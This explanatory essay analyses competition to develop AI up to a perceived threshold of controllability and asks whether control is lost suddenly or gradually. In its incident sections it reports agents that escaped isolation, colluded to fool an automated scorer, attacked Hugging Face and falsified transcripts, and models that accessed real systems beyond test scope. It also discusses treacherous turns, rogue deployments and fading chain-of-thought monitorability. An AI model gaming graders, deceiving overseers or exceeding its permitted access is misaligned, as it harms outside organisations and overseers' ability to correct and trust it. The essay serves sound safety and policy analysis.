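# Racing to the edge of perceived controllability in AI development

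## The problem of stopping before AI becomes uncontrollable

Racing to the edge of perceived controllability is a pattern of competition in artificial intelligence (AI) development. It arises when rivals believe that people can control AI systems up to some level of capability but will probably lose control above it. Each rival then has reason to develop AI up to that level but no further. Nobody knows where the level is, and rivals may estimate it differently.

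Suppose each of two states wants the most capable AI it can still control, partly for its own benefit and partly so that the other doesn't get a better one first. Neither wants a system that nobody can control, since it would be useless to its owner and might ruin both countries. So both plan to stop before that point. The plan fails if either state sets its stopping point too high, and it becomes harder to keep to as soon as one suspects that the other means to go further.

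### The terms

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In a small example from July 2026, some agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) at the American company OpenAI got out of their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development work in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). People regained control in that case, but the argument about racing is mostly about cases where they can't.

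Capability level means how able an AI system is, simplified here to a position on a single scale. This hides much about which abilities matter, because real systems are far better at some things than others. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), points out that an AI can become very dangerous without matching people at everything, because it only has to surpass them at enough things. He adds that the more abilities it surpasses people in, the harder it gets to say how capable it is.

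The danger threshold is the capability level above which loss of control becomes likely, if such a level exists. A perceived threshold is where a given government or developer believes the danger threshold lies. Governments can act only on their perceived thresholds, but their actual risk of losing control depends on the danger threshold.

Many current warnings centre on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes one way this could end badly. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their developers intended. If such a model builds the next one, the misalignment may carry over and grow, and after several rounds it could be more common and less understood. By then people would mostly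 be checking the work, and they might lack the tools to tell whether alignment was improving or worsening. Anthropic also considers the opposite possibility, that models could be aligned well enough to find fixes people have missed or to halt the work themselves.

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In June, Anthropic wrote that AI was "not there yet", meaning a system that develops its own successor with full autonomy. Three months later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, meaning AI's growing part in building the next generation of models. Both statements can be true, but if two governments agreed to stop at recursive self-improvement, one of them might think they had already passed it.

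Shared-fate deterrence is restraint based on each rival's belief that loss of control anywhere would ruin all of them. Deterrence by threat relies instead on what rivals might do to each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will disable a rival's AI project before it can threaten them, and that this prospect will produce a standoff. Shared-fate deterrence does not require anyone to threaten sabotage, because the danger comes from the AI itself, but it may still be too weak to prevent a race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will accept the risk of extinction and race anyway, because everyone shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize.

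### Why a threshold makes for a different race

If a government thinks that all advanced AI is dangerous and that every increase in capability adds to the danger, it may decide that some increases aren't worth the risk. On this view, it also gains some safety whenever a rival slows down, whatever the rival's level of capability.

A government that believes AI becomes uncontrollable only past a certain threshold sees no reason to stop before reaching it. Each step below the threshold appears to bring an advantage in trade, science or war without any loss of control, and stopping early appears to give that advantage to rivals. Accidents with present-day systems look like faults for engineers to fix, because the government assumes the dangerous region is still ahead. A government that wants to continue is also tempted to decide that the threshold is slightly further away than it thought.

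The belief that there is a threshold beyond which AI becomes uncontrollable is more cautious than the view that there is nothing to fear, because it includes a point at which to stop. Before that point, however, it can justify developing AI just as quickly.

Amodei's position is somewhat similar, though he argues for slowing down along the way. In September he wanted an extra year or two for alignment research before models reach "critical levels of capability". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so under his position development continues until then.

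Gaining an advantage with AI that stays below the danger threshold does not risk loss of control, but it carries other risks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival may pull ahead, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Only the last depends on the danger threshold. A war over who is ahead could start well below it. People could also misuse AI below the threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons, since an obedient system may help a malicious person. A government focused on the threshold may overlook these risks.

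### Three questions

People who argue about the edge of controllability are often answering different questions: whether a danger threshold exists, where it lies, and whether rival governments agree on where it lies. The last question is about what governments believe, so it could have an answer even if no threshold exists.

There are different reasons to doubt that a fixed danger threshold exists. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence, as To Vima reported in June 2026. If he is right, the industry may never reach a danger threshold with its current methods, though one could still exist at a capability level that a better method could reach. Amodei's doubt is more fundamental. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says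 that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. On that view, the threshold depends on developers' practices, so two developers at the same capability level could be on opposite sides of it, and good safety research would raise it.

A forecast of doom gives limited help in finding the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. That estimate combines how fast capability will rise, where the threshold is and whether anyone will stop in time, so a person could accept it and still not know whether next year's models are safe to train.

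Two rival governments could agree on a threshold and both be wrong, or each could believe firmly in a threshold but put it in a different place. Xi Jinping has said that AI should always remain under human control, and hardly anyone in Washington would object, but his statement doesn't define what counts as losing control. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who observes that the Chinese have many different definitions of the term. The paper also supposes that the Chinese Communist Party worries less about China's own laboratories, which it thinks it controls, than about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is an inference that isn't based on any Chinese document. If it is correct, a government's perceived threshold may depend on whose AI it is judging,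 with more room for its own developers than for foreign ones.

### Who is racing

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, the United States and China. The companies are the leading laboratories, which train the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI are the American laboratories that figure most in this debate, and Moonshot AI is one of their Chinese competitors. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), so it is somewhat idealised to describe the two states as equally eager.

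A laboratory's choices become a state's choices in several ways, most obviously because companies train the models. A country's fastest laboratory therefore largely determines how close that country is to the threshold. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, complained of a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. That race could continue without a Chinese rival, and its outcome would still determine America's position.

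The companies also work for the state and answer to it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, and in the same month the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Center for American Progress describes what amounts to a secret licensing system, under which export controls took two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. A government that can block models has some responsibility for the ones it allows. Beijing probably sees little difference between a decision by an American company and a decision by the United States.

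### Where capability stands

This is a practical problem because the systems in question are not far off. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its successor could do tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the length was doubling roughly every four months. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems.

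Judgement about what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic tested this using 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model's idea was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When the company repeated the test on moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20% of the time.

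The advances in September were larger. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, and that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Pachocki wrote that he expected progress to continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement. In the same essay, he reported that OpenAI was losing some of its ability to supervise models by reading their written reasoning, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

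### How near the danger is

The journalist Casey Newton (2026) wrote in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that AI laboratory leaders and the US government "differ sharply" on how close the danger is. The leaders say a catastrophe could come as soon as 2027, while the administration has gone back and forth between effectively licensing models and urging companies to speed up. Newton was writing after The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley that brought together laboratory executives, officials and heads of non-profit organisations on the first weekend of October 2026. Several speakers there said that it may be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems become.

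The conference rules forbade Newton from naming the speakers, and he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Public statements support his account. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That same month, Donald Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. He worried about losing to China, over which he claimed a lead of about a year, as Constantin reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

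Amodei and Trump differ partly because they are talking about different risks. Amodei's botnet would do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is far less severe than the extinction reporters asked Trump about. Someone could expect such a botnet within a year and still doubt that AI will ever cause extinction.

Both sides also have interests. Analysts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked against proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. That is a fair reason to distrust the companies' remedies, but self-interest explains less well why Hubinger would say publicly that his own employer has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The administration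 also has a motive to see the danger as remote if it has already decided that it can't slow down.

The administration is also divided. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reported that officials disagreed over whether to rein AI in, and that Trump called the warnings a hoax. Weeks later he signed a "morally binding" safety accord with the heads of AI companies and put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). American behaviour is hard to predict because the country has at least two perceived thresholds, and the people building the systems think the danger is nearer than others do.

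### The order of the work

Someone who has to keep AI development below the danger threshold, or judge whether others are doing so, first has to decide whether control would be lost suddenly or gradually, among other questions about what kind of threshold it is. A gradual loss would leave time for correction. They then have to build on that decision to estimate where the threshold lies, using the judgments of experts who disagree.

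After estimating where AI becomes uncontrollable, the next step is to predict how close rivals will go to that point. Game theory models racing formally, and laboratory experiments have tested how groups of people behave when facing an unknown threshold. The prediction depends heavily on whether shared fear restrains rivals whose estimates differ, an unresolved question in the US-China dialogue on AI.

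To stop in time, a developer or government needs a safety buffer, which is a margin deliberately left below the lowest credible danger threshold, and a stopping rule, which is a condition, set in advance, for halting development. Fishery managers have set such limits for decades, and some of their fisheries collapsed anyway, so their record is worth checking. Rivals also need a limit they can all recognise, and proposals to cap AI capability are attempts to set one. They then have to uphold that limit even when each step past it looks too small to be worth a fight.

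## Deciding whether control is lost suddenly or by degrees

People could lose control of AI suddenly or by degrees. If the loss is sudden, as the case for racing to the edge assumes, they keep control at every capability level up to the danger threshold and lose it just above. If the loss is gradual, each gain in capability weakens their control a little, and the danger threshold is only the level at which loss of control goes from unlikely to likely.

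### Why control might go suddenly

Much of the current worry about a sudden loss of control comes from recursive self-improvement. Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues (2026) make the argument at length in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The group includes AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

Chan and colleagues start from the fact that AI systems already help build AI. At Anthropic, AI completed 26% of research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, but a laboratory can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow, which could add the equivalent of millions more people. The copies would build a better model, which would in turn be a better researcher. They call the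 possible result an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less.

Forethought, a research group, weighs two opposing forces in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Better AI speeds up research, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. The number r measures the balance between them. It is how many times capability doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the effective workforce grows in step with capability. If r is 0.5, each doubling of capability takes twice as long as the one before. If r is 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. If r is above 1, they come faster and faster.

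Dong Jing's *"AI godfather" Hinton's first RSI paper* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the group's figures. Historical data from three areas of AI research put r at about 1.2 to 1.9, which would make each doubling take 11% to 28% less time than the last. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

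This argument is about speed, and by itself it doesn't show that control fails at any particular capability level. To argue that control could be lost, Chan and colleagues add that people might have little or no oversight of research that AI systems carry out themselves, so a superintelligent system could escape permanently. The risk might rise quite smoothly with capability and still seem sudden to a government, because development would go from safe to dangerous capability levels within months.

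Control could also be lost suddenly because of an AI's own incentives, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system whose goals differ from its developers' has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because they would retrain it or shut it down if they noticed the difference. That reason disappears once the system is strong enough to resist them. Its behaviour could then change sharply after a small gain in capability, even though its goals had stayed the same and every earlier test would have given a good result. When this happens would depend on the developers' defences as well as on the model.

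Some abilities also seem to appear abruptly. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that a model in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, while one in 2026 solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This may be partly because small gains in reliability compound over long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and every one must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 200 attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 60% of the time. Running a research project and evading a company's security both require long chains of such steps, so either ability could arrive within one or two generations of models.

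### Whether the feedback is strong enough

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that the process will run away. He estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith, who published the essay on his blog, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process, and because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up and accelerating takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

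Later evidence has weakened that last point the most. In a November report on Anthropic's internal progress, the independent evaluator METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused an acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Smith warns that the report relies on non-public data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. He also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. Naam was probably wrong about the acceleration, but he could still be right that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. In March, Lambert (2026) took a similar position in *Lossy self-improvement*, expecting a year or more of rapid progress but no runaway.

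Even feedback strong enough to make growth explosive need not produce sudden change. If r were 1.05, growth would be explosive in the mathematical sense, yet each doubling would be only about 3% quicker than the one before. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes the same point about the economy as a whole, where feedback that is only just strong enough may take many decades to show its effect on output.

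Economic models can predict much faster change. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated full automation of software research with 5% automation in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that such growth is harder to reach than models of this type suggest, because the time each cycle of AI improvement takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training a large model takes a long time, and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that Chan and colleagues count slow training runs among the things that could prevent an explosion.

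The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI takes over every task in AI research that people can specify. People would still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks, and he thinks this bottleneck helps keep them in control. He makes an exception for a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its own successor without people. So even a sceptic about an intelligence explosion thinks control could be lost suddenly when the last people leave the process. A regulator could probably recognise that point more easily than a level of capability.

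### Why control might go gradually

People could also lose control gradually, without any AI turning on its developers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed. Companies and states have reason to hand over the roles, because those that refuse may fall behind their rivals. Losing influence in one area also weakens people in others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. People may eventually be unable to change course, even if there was no single moment when they lost control.

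Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control by their outcomes. They derived these by placing 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used economic damage as a rough measure of both. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and the economic damage is too low for American agencies to count it as a national-level event. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

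Stix and colleagues don't mean these boundaries to be exact. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, which means their scale doesn't cover the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But they do show how gradual change could end in a sudden loss of control. As companies and governments give AI systems more access and authority, society may drift, perhaps over years, into what they call a state of vulnerability, in which the systems have or could get everything they would need to cause a loss of control. A trigger such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction would then be enough to cause one, perhaps within a few days.

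The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sorts cases by behaviour, using a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. The institute proposes watching for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from alignment. Its warning levels rise as these behaviours move out of the laboratory and become more common:

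- **Level 0:** nobody has observed any of the indicators.
- **Level 1:** they appear only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4:** incidents are widespread, three or more indicators occur together in one case, and there is evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm.
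- **Level 5:** control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work, and there is harm on a large scale.

The institute thinks loss of control will most likely happen gradually, and the levels are useful mainly if that's true. An AI that made a treacherous turn could take the world from level 1 to level 5 in one step.

### What the incidents of 2026 suggest

Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had entered real outside systems during tests. The largest case was the break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days of work at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had been trying to cheat after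 OpenAI unintentionally gave them impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, although they realised that this was out of scope and unethical. Agents also made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a warning shot and reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments.

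Anthropic disclosed four smaller cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

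In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute classified the incident more mildly, saying that the model had not escaped its sandbox (the closed test environment), and found no resulting real-world harm, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents with its models on a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

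On Apollo's scale, these incidents are probably all deviations, since people contained them and the known damage was small. The warning levels give a more worrying result. The incidents began in tests, which suggests level 1, but they reached real systems and followed a similar pattern at two companies, which is closer to level 2 or 3. The Hugging Face attack also combined several features of level 4, namely deception, unauthorised resources, pursuit of a wrong goal and an effort to conceal evidence. Apollo's scale gives the lower reading because it measures damage. There may be very little damage before a sudden loss of control, so an assessor who suspects one is coming should give more weight to behaviour.

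Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks control is being lost by degrees, but quickly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with typical cases from six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or opened an answer file they weren't supposed to see. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, in which copies keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Those copies could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, until they controlled the company's research.

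Her "more than 50%" is an impression that can't be checked against any scale. The timing of incidents is also unclear. One of Anthropic's four cases happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A count by date of disclosure would therefore show a sudden outbreak in July, partly because people had started looking. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of further incidents, most of which aren't known to have caused real-world harm. A gradual loss of control would produce many minor failures and a few serious ones, though a sudden loss could still come later.

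The incidents are even weaker evidence about a treacherous turn. An AI that was waiting for its chance would have behaved well in these tests. The agents at OpenAI were trying to fool an automated scorer and left a long record that investigators could read. It is somewhat reassuring that models misbehave before they can get away with it, because developers can then correct them. But if developers remove only the misbehaviour they can see, later models may look better without being safer. Cotra similarly worries that future agents will cover their tracks, and isn't sure there will be another warning this clear before it's too late.

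### Why an unknown cliff is like a known slope

For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether control is lost suddenly or by degrees. Suppose capability is measured from 0 to 100, and people certainly keep control below some level T and certainly lose it above T. Nobody knows T, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. A developer that goes to level x therefore has an x/100 probability of losing control, because that is the probability that T is below x. Now suppose there is no such threshold, and the probability of losing control is known to rise smoothly, equalling x/100 at level x. At level 30, the risk is 30% in both cases.

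A developer making a single choice should therefore choose the same level either way. If AI at level x is worth B(x) when people keep control of it, and losing control does harm L, the expected value is (1 − x/100) × B(x) − (x/100) × L in both cases. The choice is also the same if some values of T are more likely than others. The risk at x is then the probability that T is lower than x, and a known slope with the same risk at every level would lead to the same decision.

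This weakens the usual reason for racing up to the edge. If control is lost suddenly at some point, a government can treat the steps before that point as safe only if it knows where the point is. A government that admits it doesn't know has to treat each step as adding some risk, including the steps below its own perceived threshold.

The equivalence holds only if the slope is a rising chance of losing everything. If the damage itself rises instead, people at level 30 are certain to lose 30% of what they value. The average loss is the same as with a 30% chance of losing everything, but after a partial loss there are still people who can notice it and respond.

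Development is also a series of choices, and this makes the difference between sudden and gradual loss of control larger. Gradual loss can give developers warning signs as they advance, while sudden loss may give them none, apart from what surviving one step implies about the next.

Losing control gradually can be almost as dangerous as losing it suddenly if the harm takes time to appear. The length of tasks that models can do has recently doubled every four months. If a model's harm took a year to show, developers would by then, at that pace, have models that could do tasks eight times as long, and the same harm might already be on its way from each of those.

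Sudden and gradual losses of control also differ in how easily people can reverse them, and a gradual loss might be permanent. A country that had handed its administration and much of its economy to AI over 20 years might be unable to take them back, even if every off switch still worked. A sudden failure in a well-isolated laboratory could be easier to undo.

### How an assessor can tell them apart

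The most useful evidence is probably a series of results from successive models on the same tests, with the same effort put into looking for misbehaviour each time. If testers search harder on later models, they may find more misbehaviour even though the models behave no worse. A steady rise in misbehaviour would suggest that control is being lost by degrees. A flat record shows much less, because people would see one both if control were secure and if it were about to be lost suddenly.

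An assessor should also check whether a model behaves worse when it believes that nobody is watching or that misbehaviour would succeed. If it does, a sudden loss of control is more likely, and its ordinary test results are worth little. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer, including whether the agents' misbehaviour emerged suddenly, whether particular training runs caused it, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

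For recursive self-improvement, the signs are in the research process. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast capability is rising, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Ord's analysis suggests that they should also report the time between model generations. If AI does more of the research each month but the generations don't come any faster, an explosion is less likely. If Narayanan is right, it also matters which decisions still need a person. However, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data may fit several views, and nobody may be able to detect or rule out an explosion in advance.

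Gradual disempowerment calls for a practical test of whether people could still manage without AI systems. An assessor could ask a ministry or a company each year how long it would take to go back to working without AI, and see whether that time is increasing.

Whether control is lost suddenly or by degrees matters most for deciding when to stop. If the loss is gradual and the signs appear promptly, a developer can set a stopping rule based on what it observes and keep a smaller safety buffer. If the loss is sudden, the developer has to set the limit beforehand from an uncertain estimate of the threshold. Similarly, rivals negotiating a shared limit can tighten it after a bad incident if the loss is gradual, but if it is sudden, the first bad incident may come too late for a tighter limit to help.

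## Estimating the danger threshold when experts disagree

Nobody has observed the danger threshold, so any estimate of it depends on judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. Some think the next few generations of models could cross it, while others think no model of the present kind ever will. To reflect this uncertainty, an estimate has to give a range or a probability distribution instead of a single level.

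Most experts name an event or condition that they expect to come with loss of control, such as AI taking over AI research. Few name a capability level, so an assessor has to work out how capable AI would be at that point.

### Where experts place it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold one of the most pessimistic positions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, people will lose control of it and everyone will die. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour, so the model may end up with goals that nobody intended. That does little harm while the model is weak, but people would have no second chance if it became strong enough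 to defeat them.

This argument is about methods and doesn't place the threshold at any particular level short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could. When OpenAI published figures in November on how well its successive models predict text, he replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If he is right, a developer could measure precisely how well a model predicts text and still not know what it can do.

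Anthropic's June report considers three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people still set its direction, or AI builds its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expects the second on present evidence and considers a stall unlikely. It discusses losing control of the models mainly in connection with the third. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks recursive self-improvement is perhaps two years away. He also thinks Anthropic understates the danger, partly because self-improving models might communicate in ways that people can't understand.

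In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the crisis comes in the autumn of 2027, when AI is better than the best people at AI research. A fictional American company discovers that such a model is working against it and has to decide whether to keep using it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that actual progress by November 2026 was several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

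Pachocki is more concerned with monitorability, which is how well people can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. In September, Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. Two months later, Pachocki (2026) and 14 colleagues gave reasons to expect this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing anything down, and some later training gives them more control over what they write. On this view, the threshold depends on both the quality of the monitoring and the capability of the model.

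Other experts doubt that present systems can reach the threshold. LeCun, for example, expects language models to fall short of human intelligence. In the Scientific American article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he saw no real cause for concern. He thinks the growing share of code written by AI shows that the technology is helpful, but doesn't see it as "a great leap".

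Evidence since June has weakened these doubts more than it has weakened the warnings. Models have proved famous mathematical conjectures, which few people would have expected of systems close to their limits. However, computers can check proofs automatically, and the doubters could still be right about work that is harder to check. Anthropic also acknowledges that more data and computing power might be unable to produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

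### What surveys ask

Researchers usually survey experts about when some kind of AI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is. Neither answer gives the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous, and both depend heavily on how the question is worded.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest such survey, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how the questions were phrased.

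The answers about catastrophe were also inconsistent. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Opinions also varied widely. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They answered in 2023, before AI agents could do hours of work alone, so the figures are a poor guide to what experts believe now.

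METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, uses a more exact unit, effective compute. To compare two models, forecasters estimated how many times the earlier model's computing power it would take to match the later model's abilities using only the methods available when the earlier one was made. They assumed that a team had about three months to adapt to the extra power. If the later model used twice the computing power and its methods were twice as efficient, the answer would be four.

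A survey could ask experts to estimate the threshold as the factor by which effective compute would have to grow from today's best model before loss of control became likely. Their answers would still be guesses, but they would all be on the same scale.

### Training compute and task length

Governments and developers have no direct measure of how far AI is from the danger threshold, so they rely on measurable stand-ins that change as AI advances.

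Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is an attractive measure because a developer can plan it in advance and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips. But it misses improvements in methods. If a government froze training compute while efficiency doubled every year, effective compute would still grow eightfold in three years. Something like this may already be happening, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training, would reflect many efficiency gains, and OpenAI has proposed it as a basis for limits.

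METR's time horizon is closer to what people mean by capability. It is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

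The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that error equals only about four months of progress. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

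Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who treats the horizon as a scale of capability would misjudge how much AI improved in its early years.

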